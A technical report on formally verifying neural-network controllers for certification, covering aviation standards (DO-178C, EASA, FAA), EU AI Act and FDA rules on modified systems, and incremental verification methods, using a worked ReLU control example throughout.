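DO-178B, the 1992 version of DO-178, mentioned formal methods only as an alternative, and *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) notes that applicants carried the whole burden of convincing the authority. Under a later supplement, DO-333, applicants can get credit for formal methods without first justifying them as an alternative, as the NASA report *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* explains. In *DO-333 case studies*, Cofer and Miller show what such evidence looks like for a flight guidance system, using theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation, which includes bound propagation.

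Proof is therefore admissible in itself, but DO-178C assumes that people wrote the software. It calls for code to be traceable to requirements, and it uses structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised, to find code that no requirement accounts for. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) argues that neither works for a neural network, because no single weight represents a design decision and full coverage is too easy to achieve. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, say that one test case can be enough for full coverage.

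Even a stricter measure doesn't help much. Suppose the tests must show each ReLU node in the running example both active and inactive. Two tests do this, since both nodes are active at x = −2 and inactive at x = 2. But a different network,

u = 20 ReLU(0.05 − x) − 20 ReLU(−0.05 − x) − 1

gives the same outputs in both tests and also reaches full coverage. Near zero it computes −20x instead of −x, so the motor swings from full push one way to full push the other as x moves from −0.05 to 0.05. A proof about every state between −4 and 4 leaves no such gaps for the property it covers.

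Cofer therefore proposes formal methods as one way to justify the absence of unintended behaviour in simple networks, even at level A. By "simple" he means networks whose inputs are a few numbers of known range, not images. Closed-loop verifiers also handle these networks best.

### From a safety requirement to a proved property

The software rules do not cover the first premise. The 2011 proposal explains that DO-178B took the safety requirements as inputs. The standard addressed verification (whether the software meets its requirements) but not validation (whether those requirements are the right ones). A correct proof of the wrong property could therefore satisfy the software objectives. System engineers have to justify the property separately, in the aircraft's safety assessment.

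Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, lists numbered objectives that EASA expects applicants to meet. Objective LM-10 is to verify the trained model against its requirements. EASA recommends testing for this, with an analysis to confirm that the tests cover every requirement.

A control envelope supplies a written requirement for the network, which addresses Bezzecchi and colleagues' objection that a trained network's intended behaviour comes from its data rather than from written requirements. In the running example, the requirement is that for every x between −5 and 5, the network shall choose a u that keeps 1.2x + u between −5 and 5. The two-part method also suits the way aviation divides the work. System engineers prove that any controller meeting the requirement keeps the plant safe, and software engineers show that the network meets it. A reachability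 proof is harder to divide because one computation covers the network and the plant together.

The requirement can still be incomplete. In the vertical collision avoidance study, a network that always output "clear of conflict" would have passed. Cofer also describes a Marabou analysis of a Boeing collision avoidance network. The ownship always turned away when the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, but it did not when an intruder approached head-on at the minimum distance. Checking only the first case would not have revealed this.

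Closed-loop verification reduces this risk because it checks directly whether a collision can happen. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, computed all the ways an encounter could unfold under networks inspired by ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. They proved both horizontal and vertical systems safe under assumed limits on how the aircraft move, and they suggest the method as a way to certify such networks for real aircraft. When they relaxed those limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters and had to modify the controllers, for example by making them alert more readily. A regulator would have to judge whether the limits are realistic, because analyzing the network can't establish that.

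### The network analysed and the network installed

Developers rarely install exactly the network they trained. They strip out parts used only for training, convert the file to another format, and may remove some connections or store the weights at lower precision. EASA calls the original the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft the inference model. Objective IMP-06 asks applicants to verify that none of these changes has damaged the properties they rely on. EASA expects this to require specific methods such as formal methods, which is stronger support for proof than it gives in any other LM or IMP objective discussed here.

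A small change during conversion can invalidate a verified envelope. Suppose the conversion stores the constant in the first node of the running example as 0.75 instead of 1. For states below −1, the network's push falls from 1 to 0.75. A state of −4 then moves to −4.05, then −4.11, and never returns, so the region from −4 to 4 is no longer invariant. Yet a test run from −3 still looks acceptable, because the state moves back and settles at about −0.31.

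EASA also asks applicants to state how much the inference model's outputs may differ from the trained model's. Applicants can derive this limit from an envelope. For the region from −4 to 4, the limit is its slack of 0.2. The faulty constant changes the output by 0.25, which exceeds this limit. EASA also mentions comparing the models by running both on the same test data, which is simpler but guarantees nothing about the states between the test points.

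The main objection to this premise is that most verifiers analyse real numbers, while the aircraft's computer uses rounded ones. EASA permits changing the number format after training if the behaviour stays within the stated tolerances. Graphics processors are more difficult. EASA says that existing guidance does not account for their complex internal interference and unpredictable timing, and that they will need their own. Another answer is to verify the installed model on the target hardware. If all the properties are verified there, EASA drops the separate objective, IMP-07, to analyse differences between the training and target platforms.

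### Whether the tool can be trusted

DO-330 is the standard for qualifying software tools. An applicant generally has to qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required activity and nobody checks its output. This applies to a network verifier when the applicant wants certification credit for its answer, since no engineer can inspect millions of cases by hand. Qualification requires evidence that the tool meets its stated requirements, and the amount of evidence depends on what the tool does and how critical the software is.

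Most network verifiers are research programs that change every year, and the 2026 competition showed that many still make errors. Other formal tools have faced this problem before. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* identified obstacles to qualifying existing tools and proposed remedies, with open-source tools as examples. A later NASA project, described in *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report*, simulated the DO-330 qualification of two tool sets. It also investigated chains of tools, which matter here because many proofs about controllers pass results from one program to another. In the vancomycin study, for example, three tools had to agree on the same condition.

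An applicant could avoid qualifying the verifier by having it output a proof that a smaller program checks. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, applies this reasoning to AI-based tools. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but if people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. On this principle, an AI system could write the proof if a qualified checker approved it. The fastest neural network verifiers, however, don't yet output complete proofs.

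The training software is less of a problem. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA wants it qualified only if the applicant claims credit for it, and prefers that applicants not depend on it.

### Knowing when the proof applies

EASA ties its evidence to the operating domain. Objective LM-12, for example, asks applicants to verify throughout the domain that small fluctuations in the inputs, such as sensor noise, do not disrupt the model's output. If an envelope covers only part of the domain, the applicant still needs evidence for the rest. If the designer of the running example declares a domain of −8 to 8 but proves safety only from −5 to 5, more testing of the remaining states won't help, because the system is unsafe there. The designer has to declare a smaller domain or add a stronger fallback.

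The shape of the region causes another difficulty, because designers often describe an operating domain as a list of ranges, while the edge of an envelope usually depends on several variables together. For the car that brakes at 6 m/s², the envelope is d ≥ v²/12. A domain that allows any speed up to 20 m/s must start 33.3 metres from the wall. This excludes a car at 10 metres travelling at 5 m/s, although it needs only 2.1 metres to stop. If the domain starts at 10 metres instead, the speed limit drops to just under 11 m/s. Using the formula as the boundary avoids this loss, and a runtime monitor can evaluate it easily. Werner and colleagues point out that EASA sets objectives for the operating domain but has no guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them, so an applicant would have to agree on such a boundary with EASA.

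A monitor can misread the state or miss a change in the plant, so the usual response is to add runtime assurance of the kind that ASTM standardised. Cofer describes a collision avoidance demonstration in which a neural network and a backup planner each generated a route. A separate component predicted the outcome of both routes, compared these predictions with the intruder's predicted path, and selected a route. The tests included a deliberately defective network.

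The safety argument then depends on the trusted parts, as in any Simplex design. A proof about the network can still show the regulator that the backup will rarely have to intervene.

### What EASA and Collins found

In ForMuLA, a joint study published in April 2023, EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace investigated how formal methods could help meet the learning assurance objectives. Learning assurance is EASA's term for finding and correcting errors in a data-driven development process. The test case was a deep network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing in an aircraft. Maintenance staff on the ground use its output.

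EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that formal methods can help to assess a model's stability (objective LM-12 in the numbering of Issue 02), its robustness (LM-13), and whether it behaves as intended (LM-10). The study demonstrated all three uses on the bearing network, and used statistical methods to help with data quality. EASA concluded that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs.

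In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) wanted to show that small changes in the readings do not change the estimate much, and that the estimate responds in the right direction when the readings show a steady trend. Both properties should hold for every input, but to make the problem manageable, they checked them only around the points of the test dataset. Their method combines over-approximation, which can prove a property, with simulation, which can find a violation. They left for future work how closely these local checks approximate the global properties.

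Collins also submitted a network for this task to the annual verification competition. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's checks for the second property shift the readings by between 5% and 20% from a given point.

ForMuLA is good evidence that EASA is willing to consider proofs for named objectives, but much weaker evidence about envelopes. The bearing network doesn't control anything, so there is no closed loop, and Kirov and colleagues warn that their "stability" is not stability in the control-theory sense. Their result resembles a set of robustness balls, and the union of such balls is not an envelope.

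The concept paper reflects the same experience. For LM-13, on robustness in adverse conditions, EASA calls formal methods "promising" but says that current research appears to limit them to local evaluations. This is fair for large networks with many inputs but too pessimistic for small controllers, since an invariance proof covers every state in its region. EASA's next research project, MLEAP, took up ForMuLA's results and included a more relevant test case, drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu. EASA lists it as one of the project's three applications, alongside speech recognition for air traffic control and visual inspection.

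### The European route in late 2026

EASA can already handle individual applications through special conditions, which are requirements a regulator adds when its normal rules do not cover a new technology. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is EASA's special condition for small aeroplanes, and it requires applicants to meet every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper. A proof can therefore satisfy only part of what EASA requires. Issue 02 updates the objectives but states that it is not definitive guidance and doesn't guarantee approval.

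EASA published its first proposal for permanent rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that could later extend to other parts of aviation. A second proposal will connect this framework to the rules for particular areas, such as aircraft design. An industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to describe a development process that regulators can recognise, as they already recognise DO-178C.

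| Document | Learning methods covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Supervised and unsupervised | Published in March 2024 as guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | Supervised and unsupervised | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses still awaited in September |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning | Published in June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
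| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Supervised, with no learning in operation | Draft in early December 2026, due by 31 December |

Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA intends to extend the NPA's framework to reinforcement learning later. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes the proposal's status in September. EASA (2026) says that Proposed Issue 03 also covers "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Both additions matter for controllers because many of them are trained by reinforcement learning, and a controller that acts on its own does more than assist a pilot.

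The joint standard has been delayed. Slides from its committee, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), set a target of June 2026 and mentioned about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives the end of December as the target and lists a committee meeting on 7 December. The committee has left reinforcement learning for a second issue of the standard, and a report on what that would require is due in June 2027.

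Regulators have a reason to exclude reinforcement learning, because most of their evidence concerns the learning process and they have less experience with processes that have no fixed set of correct answers. The exclusion is still odd mathematically, since an invariance proof depends on the network's weights and not on how it acquired them. A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by training a network to imitate an optimiser or a table, as engineers did for ACAS Xu, because this counts as supervised learning.

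The limits on criticality are harder to avoid. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no machine learning at levels A or B, and the first issue of ED-324 covers nothing above level C. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that it set these boundaries deliberately, so that innovation can develop within manageable limits. At level D, the rules require so little that a proof may not be worth the effort. Cofer notes that they call for black-box testing against the software's requirements and don't cover unintended functions. Under the current plans, an envelope could therefore make the most difference at level C, although the case for proof is strongest at level A.

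### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. It settles new questions through issue papers, which record what the FAA and an applicant have agreed on how a product will show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an example from Collins, whose Recommended Cruise Level function uses a small neural network to suggest efficient altitudes to the pilot. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins and the FAA chose a level D function because the pilot makes the decision.

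Collins submitted descriptions of the network, its operating domain, and its training data and process, along with test results. The FAA agreed to a means of compliance on that basis and recorded it in an approved issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no verified region in their account. The search found no approved product whose certification case relied on one.

The FAA's approach suits envelopes better than the European one in one respect. The FAA has criticised the draft of ED-324 for concentrating on the development process instead of the finished system, and a proof about fixed weights is evidence about the finished system. But the characteristics that the FAA wants applicants to address mostly describe the model's outputs, including their precision, expected error and sensitivity to changes in the input. A verifier could bound the sensitivity over the whole operating domain.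 Closed-loop safety is not among these characteristics, so an applicant would have to persuade the FAA to accept an envelope as evidence too.

Unlike a general rule, an issue paper gives a clear answer to only one applicant, and the next applicant with a different controller may have to negotiate again. Bezzecchi and colleagues worry that companies will have to do the work twice if the two authorities ask for different evidence, and recommend joint pilot projects and mutual recognition of findings.

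### Road vehicles

The car industry already has ISO/PAS 8800:2024, a published document on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) lists it alongside ISO 22440, a draft on functional safety and AI systems. That draft has an appendix about qualifying AI tools, so the trust premise arises there too.

The greater difference is who has to accept the argument. In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no authority approves the design before sale. A carmaker can therefore decide for itself that an envelope is good evidence, and can sell the car even though there is no agreed way to use an envelope for certification. Regulators and courts may examine that decision after an accident or a recall.

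### What approval needs besides the proof

Even if all five premises hold, an envelope addresses only some of the regulator's concerns. EASA also wants evidence about data quality, the repeatability of training, what the system explains to its users, and whether the human role is realistic, and the proof for the running example provides none of it.

An applicant could argue that a proof makes some of this evidence redundant, but the argument holds only for the proved property. Under Objective LM-14, for example, applicants check statistical limits on how the model will perform on unseen data, and a proof that covers every possible input already covers the unseen ones. But a network that keeps an aircraft safe by giving constant needless alerts could have the proved property and still perform badly, so the applicant still needs data to show that the system is useful. Under the 2022 special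 condition, the applicant also has to address each applicable objective, whatever the proof covers.

Regulators also set targets for how often failures may occur. For large airliners, a catastrophic failure should generally be rarer than once in a billion flight hours. A proof gives no such rate, because it shows only that the system is safe while the assumptions hold. In the taxiing example from the previous section, the proof holds only if vision errors stay within limits that covered 99.68% of those observed. If a 20-second run used one image per second and the errors were independent, about 6% of runs would contain at least one error outside the limits. The proof would not cover those runs, though many would still end safely.

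An applicant who wants to use the envelope as evidence of meeting a failure-rate target has to estimate how often its assumptions fail. This still requires statistics, but it is often easier than estimating the accident rate directly, because accidents are too rare to count in a test programme, whereas each flight provides thousands of measurements of the disturbance or the sensor error. The estimate is hardest to defend for conditions that did not occur in the test flights.

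## Why changing the network voids the proof

Companies keep changing products after approval. They retrain a network on new data, compress it to fit a cheaper computer, or connect it to a different sensor. After any of these changes, the old proof no longer shows that the installed system is safe.

### A theorem about one function

Once training has fixed its weights, a network is a mathematical function. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) calls the original function f and uses f′ for the function that results from fine-tuning, which means training a finished network further in small steps. A proof that f keeps the plant in a region applies only to f. The proof is still valid for f after the company installs f′, but it does not show that f′ keeps the plant in that region.

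The proof is void after the change because it is about f, not f′. The property is false for f′ if f′ lets the plant leave the region from some state inside it, and the void proof leaves open whether this can happen. The new controller may even be safer than the old one, but someone still has to show that it is safe.

What matters is the function rather than the weights. In the running example, doubling the numbers inside both ReLU nodes and halving the nodes' outputs gives

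u = ½ ReLU(2 − 2x) − ½ ReLU(−2 − 2x) − 1

Two weights and a constant have changed in each half of the formula, but the output is the same for every x. The old proof applies to this network once someone shows that the old and new formulas are equivalent.

### One change, two outcomes

Suppose retraining reduces the output of the network in the running example to 90% of its former value in every state. The regions from −4.9 to 4.9 and from −4 to 4 were both invariant before retraining.

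| Edge of the region | Next state, old network | Next state, new network | Still invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 4.88 | 4.98 | No |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.9 | Yes |

From 4.9, the state now goes to 4.98, then 5.08, and passes the accident limit of 10 at the fifteenth step. From 4, it goes to 3.9, then 3.78, and continues towards zero. The same 10% change therefore invalidates one envelope but not the other.

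The difference comes from how much slack each region had. Wherever the old network pushed with full strength, the new one pushes 0.1 less. That loss exceeds the larger region's slack of 0.02 but not the smaller region's slack of 0.2. The new limit is x = 4.5, where the plant's growth of 0.2x equals the new network's strongest push of 0.9.

Both old proofs are void, including the one whose conclusion is still true. The proof for the region from −4 to 4 relied on the network outputting −1 for every state between 1 and 4, but the new network outputs −0.9. Redoing the calculation takes a moment here but could take days for a real controller.

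### What each change invalidates

A closed-loop proof depends on the function from state to action, the plant's equations, the states it covers, and the states that count as accidents. The table shows which of these a change affects. The last column starts from the original network and the −4 to 4 envelope.

| Change | What no longer matches the proof | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | The function, possibly everywhere | Any outcome is possible |
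| Fine-tuning | The function, usually by a small amount | With 10% less output, the envelope survives |
| Pruning (removing nodes or connections) | The function | Removing the first node leaves no envelope |
| Quantisation (storing weights with fewer digits) | The function, by an amount that depends on the number format | Storing a constant of 1 as 0.75 destroys the envelope |
| New input scaling | The function, although the weights are the same | If the network reads a tenth of the true state, the envelope is lost |
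| Different plant | The plant's equations | At 30% growth per step, the limit falls to 3.33 |
| Wider operating domain | Nothing, but the proof does not cover the added states | A domain from −8 to 8 includes states that lead to an accident |
| New obstacle | The list of accidents | With accidents above 3, the region is still invariant but no longer safe |

Pruning either node removes half of the network's nodes, but the effect on the plant depends on which node is removed. If the motor can push no harder than 1, removing the second node makes no difference to the plant, because it only changes the network's output to pushes stronger than the motor can deliver. Removing the first node makes the network push downwards in every state, and the state then falls without limit from any start below 5.

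A change in input scaling is easy to miss because the network file stays the same. If a new sensor reports a tenth of the old reading, the output becomes −x/10 and the next state is 1.1x. Every nonzero state then moves away from zero.

Changing another component can also void the proof. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank on regulation, describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' surgical risk and another uses the score to suggest anaesthetic doses. The first system's provider recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The dosing system is unchanged, but the scores it receives may now fall outside the range its developers tested. If they had proved a property of the dosing system for that range, the proof would not cover scores outside it.

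When the operating domain widens, the old theorem still holds for the installed system, so only the added states need a proof. Cheng and Yan studied this with a one-tenth-scale car that follows a track by camera. They verified the later layers of its network for the range of values those layers received from the training images, plus a buffer. During driving, some images produced values outside that range. Engineers who find such images usually want to retrain the network on them as well as widen the domain, so the domain and the network often change together.

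How much of the work is lost depends on the method of proof. A change to either the network or the plant voids an entire reachability analysis. With the two-part method, retraining voids the check of the network but not the proof of the control envelope. The envelope proof may still hold even for a new plant if it covers any braking rate B, as the proof for the car approaching a wall does. If worn brakes reduce B from 6 to 5 m/s², the distance to the wall at which a car travelling at 20 m/s may still accelerate rises from 36.0 to 42.8 metres, and the engineer has to check the network again with the new value of B.

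### Why retraining is not a local edit

Suppose the designer of the running example wants a slightly stronger push at x = 0.5, with an output of −0.6 instead of −0.5. In ordinary code, a programmer could add a rule that outputs −0.6 whenever x is between 0.4 and 0.6. The next state from that range lies between −0.12 and 0.12, and the rest of the old proof still applies because nothing else has changed.

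Training has no such rule to add. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how strongly each weight and constant affects the output at x = 0.5 and adjusts each one in proportion. A single step, just large enough to correct this output, gives

u = 0.98 ReLU(0.96 − 1.02x) − ReLU(−1 − x) − 1.04

| x | Old output | New output | New next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
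| 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 4.9 | −1 | −1.04 | 4.84 |
| −4.9 | 1 | 0.90 | −4.98 |

The output at 0.5 is now correct, but training on that one example, near the middle of the region, has also reduced the push at −4.9 by 10%, so the region from −4.9 to 4.9 is no longer invariant. The network also now pushes when the state is at zero, so the system settles at about −0.12 instead of at zero.

This happens because distant states share weights. The first node is active at both 0.5 and −4.9, and the final constant is added in every state, so correcting the output at one state also shifts it at the other. In a large network, two distant inputs may have few active nodes in common and the effect may be tiny, but nothing guarantees this. Engineers often include old training examples alongside the new ones to preserve the old behaviour, but this limits the change only at those examples, not at the states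 between them.

Editing ordinary code can also have distant effects, for example through a shared variable, but the programmer can usually trace which parts of the program depend on the edited line and review only those. In a neural network, almost every output depends on almost every weight, so tracing the effects of a changed weight rules out very few outputs.

### What a new analysis costs

The eight collision avoidance analyses by Teuber and colleagues took about 28 hours in total on a laptop processor. A company that only needed to know whether each network was safe, without listing every violation, could have stopped at the first counterexample, which would have taken about four hours in total. Neither figure includes the time to prove the control envelope, which is still valid after retraining.

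Other analyses take much longer. The ACAS Xu map described earlier took about 12 days, so a company that retrained its networks every week could not finish a new map on the same computer before the next retraining. Extra computers would help, because each cell of the map is a separate problem. They would help less if the new network were also larger, because the time needed to list all of a network's counterexample regions doubles, in the worst case, with each added ReLU node.

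A method that relies on a certificate function may need a new search for that function as well as a new check. With the 90% network, the old Lyapunov function V(x) = |x| still works, but its level sets are envelopes only below 4.5 instead of 5. With the network retrained at x = 0.5, the true limit is about 4.5 on the negative side and at least 5 on the positive side. Because |x| is symmetric, the smaller limit applies to both sides. A lopsided function would recover the difference, but someone has to find it, which for larger systems means repeating the loop of training and counterexamples. In 2024 Teuber and colleagues still quoted an assessment that scalable verification of learned certificate functions "remains an open problem". Verifiers have become much faster since then, but a faster check does not guarantee that the search will find a candidate that passes.

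People also have to review the training data again, confirm that the installed file matches the analysed one, and test whether the controller still does its job well. If this takes weeks, a controller with a known fault may stay in service in the meantime. The time and effort of repeating the verification are the main reason for interest in methods that reuse parts of an old proof, and in runtime monitors, whose proof does not depend on the network.

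### Changes to an approved aircraft

Regulators do not ask whether the old theorem still applies. They ask whether a change could affect safety enough to need a new approval.

In Europe and the United States, a change to an approved aircraft design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on the characteristics that matter for airworthiness, such as weight, strength, reliability and operation. Every other change is major. Major changes generally need the aviation authority's approval, but a manufacturer with the right authorisation can approve minor changes itself.

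Under EASA's guidance for conventional software, a change to level A or B code is major unless it only varies a parameter within a range that the earlier verification covered. A network's weights are parameters, but an ordinary proof covers only one set of them. For a retrained controller to qualify for this exception, the manufacturer would need a proof that holds for every set of weights within stated limits. At level C, the highest level EASA initially allows for machine learning, the guidance treats only deep changes to the code as major. It is unclear whether changing weights throughout a network would count as a deep change.

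The FAA distinguishes "learned AI", which finishes training before installation, from "learning AI", which keeps adapting in operation. According to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), the FAA's roadmap gives learning AI extra oversight through runtime monitoring and continued safety evaluation. A retrained controller installed as a new version is still learned AI, and the manufacturer can verify it beforehand. If a controller adapts in flight, its first update voids the proof, so its safety case would have to rely on a trusted monitor and fallback. The paper proposes adding oversight of retraining to the existing certification process and finds that practical guidance for systems already in operation is still vague.

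### Substantial modification under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires every AI system it classes as high-risk to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the legal requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only its current user will continue to use it. CERRE explains that a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. CERRE's examples of changes that may affect compliance include retraining on new data that alters a system's accuracy for different groups of people. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds a change of operating system or software architecture.

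Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment, but only in systems that continue to learn in service. A controller with fixed weights does not, so the exemption does not cover it. However, the definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes. According to CERRE, the hospital's recalibrated risk score would probably not be a substantial modification if a change control plan had covered the update.

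A provider could base such a plan on a proof. For the running example, the plan might allow any new weights for which a verifier proves that every state from −4 to 4 stays in that range. The 90% network would qualify under this plan, but not under one that named the range from −4.9 to 4.9. The Commission's guidelines might settle whether a condition like this describes a planned change precisely enough, but it was still preparing them when CERRE's paper appeared in June.

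If the retrained controller does need a new assessment, the provider may not have to start again. CERRE points to the Commission's Blue Guide on product rules, under which manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. With the two-part method, the provider could submit the old control envelope unchanged and repeat only the check of the network.

These rules reach fewer controllers than they might seem to. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and took effect on 27 July, postponed the high-risk requirements and moved machinery out of the Act's direct reach:

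| Controller | Main rule on changes | When the AI requirements apply |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component of a water or power supply | Substantial modification under the AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device that needs outside assessment | Substantial modification under the AI Act, alongside medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Industrial machine | Substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028, through new machinery rules |
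| Aircraft | Minor and major changes under aviation law | When aviation rules include them |

When the Commission writes aviation rules, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements cover areas such as risk management and accuracy, and do not include the reassessment rule in Article 43.

Retraining could also bring an older controller under the Act. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, and then the provider has to comply in full. The recital that explains this exemption does not mention retraining, so a provider cannot rule out that new weights count as a significant design change.

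The company that retrains the controller may not be the one that built it. An operator who substantially modifies the controller takes over the provider's legal duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. A hospital that fine-tuned a dosing network would need at least this information and access, because it could not repeat the proof without knowing the exact condition that the first proof established.

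### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more explicit procedure for planned changes. Normally, a manufacturer must make a new submission before it sells a device with a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the manufacturer to include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without another submission.

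In its guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and installing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For a product based on the vancomycin controller, the planned modification could be new weights for the same network, trained on more recent patient records. The protocol could require the manufacturer to repeat the Marabou check on every new version and reject any version for which Marabou finds a violation or runs out of time. It would also need a test of whether the treatment works, which the Marabou check does not cover.

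Such a plan would not cover every change that leaves the software unchanged. For example, the manufacturer might want to sell the same controller for children, whose bodies eliminate the drug at different rates. The weights would be identical, but the plant and the intended patients would be new. The manufacturer would have to repeat the dosing check with the children's rates and, unless the FDA had already authorised that use, make a new submission.

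## Reusing a proof after the network changes

Incremental verification means proving a property of a changed network by reusing work from the proof for the old one. It can save time because many updates are small. For instance, storing the weights with fewer digits changes almost every weight but usually shifts the output only slightly, so most of the old proof may still hold. How much an engineer can reuse depends on what the old proof produced, such as a known slack, a list of cases or a certificate function.

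### Bounding the difference between two networks

An engineer can sometimes extend an old proof to a new network without analysing the closed loop again, by comparing the change in output with the slack. The output of the 90% network from the previous section differs from the old network's by at most 0.1. This is less than the slack of 0.2 in the proof for the region from −4 to 4, so that proof carries over, but it is more than the slack of 0.02 in the proof for the region from −4.9 to 4.9, so that one doesn't.

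The general condition also involves two sensitivities. Let ε be the largest difference between the two networks' outputs at any state in the region. Let L be the most that the next state can move per unit of change in the action, and let K be the most that the barrier function B can change per unit of distance between states. If the old proof shows that B is at least s after every step from the region, the new network also keeps the plant in the region whenever

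K × L × ε ≤ s

In the running example, K and L are both 1. If the plant responded twice as strongly to the action, the same slack would allow only half as much change.

A region can fail this condition and still be safe. A network that pushes 10% harder than the old one also differs from it by 0.1, which is too much for the region from −4.9 to 4.9. But from 4.9, the new network moves the state to 4.78, while the old one moved it to 4.88. Meeting the condition guarantees only that the envelope still holds. The network retrained at x = 0.5 differs from the old one by at most about 0.1 between −4 and 4, so the region from −4 to 4 stays invariant, but the system no longer settles at zero.

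Proofs that cover a limited time are more fragile because the difference between the networks acts at every step and can grow. Starting from x = 6, the old network takes the state to 9.3 after eight steps. With the 90% network, a difference of 0.1 per step grows to 1.65 over the same eight steps, so the state ends at 10.95, past the accident limit of 10.

Finding ε is itself a verification problem. Bounding each network's output separately and subtracting the bounds usually gives a value that is far too large, because it compares the old network's output at one state with the new network's output at another. In the running example, the old output lies between −1 and 1 and the new one between −0.9 and 0.9, so subtraction allows a difference of 1.9.

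Differential verification tracks the difference between two networks through their layers. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, credit the tool ReluDiff (2020) with introducing the idea. If a ReLU node receives z in one network and z − Δ in the other, the difference between its outputs, ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − Δ), lies between 0 and Δ, so the node cannot enlarge the difference. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a version that carries three zonotopes forward, one for each network and one for the difference. All three share coefficients, which keeps the two networks' outputs for the same input paired.

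Even bounding the difference may require splitting the inputs. In the running example, the two networks differ by a tenth of the old output. For x between −4 and 4, interval arithmetic puts the old output between −4 and 4, so it bounds the difference by 0.4, twice the slack. Splitting the input range at −1 and 1, where the formula changes, gives the exact maximum difference of 0.1.

According to *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026), these methods give tighter bounds than standard verifiers when the networks have the same architecture and similar weights. The paper uses them to compare a network with a copy that has polynomial activation functions. The approach therefore suits quantisation and fine-tuning better than retraining from scratch, which can produce a network with similar outputs but very different weights.

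### Restarting from the old proof's cases

Bound propagation computes a set for each layer that contains every value the layer can output. In 2020, Cheng and Yan proposed storing these sets and using them to check each layer of the new network separately. Each new layer must map the stored set before it into the stored set after it, and the last layer must produce only permitted outputs. If every check succeeds, the property holds for the new network. The checks are small and can run in parallel.

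For states between 1 and 4 in the running example, the old proof recorded that both nodes output 0. The 90% network has the same nodes, so both still output 0, and its last layer turns these zeros into −0.9. Any output of −0.8 or below keeps the next state from rising above 4, so this part of the old proof still works.

If one layer fails its check, the engineer can enlarge that layer's set and carry it forward through the later layers until the result fits inside a stored set. In the worst case it never fits, and the whole network needs a new analysis. But stored sets are often larger than necessary. In a small example by Cheng and Yan, the stored limit on one node was 12, while an exact calculation for a wider range of inputs gave a maximum of 6.2.

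Cheng and Yan tested the idea on their one-tenth-scale car by fine-tuning the later layers of its network four times. The new checks took 38%, 4%, 5% and 9% of the original time, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks. When they widened the input range without changing the weights, the checks took between 0.2% and 5% of the original time.

Ugare and colleagues' tool IVAN reuses the cases that branch and bound produced for the original network. Each split separates the inputs that make one node active from those that make it inactive, so the final cases cover every input whatever the weights are. IVAN can therefore start by checking the new network on each of these cases, and it splits a case further only if the check is inconclusive. The method is sound and complete for ReLU networks however much the weights have changed, though verification may take longer after a large change.

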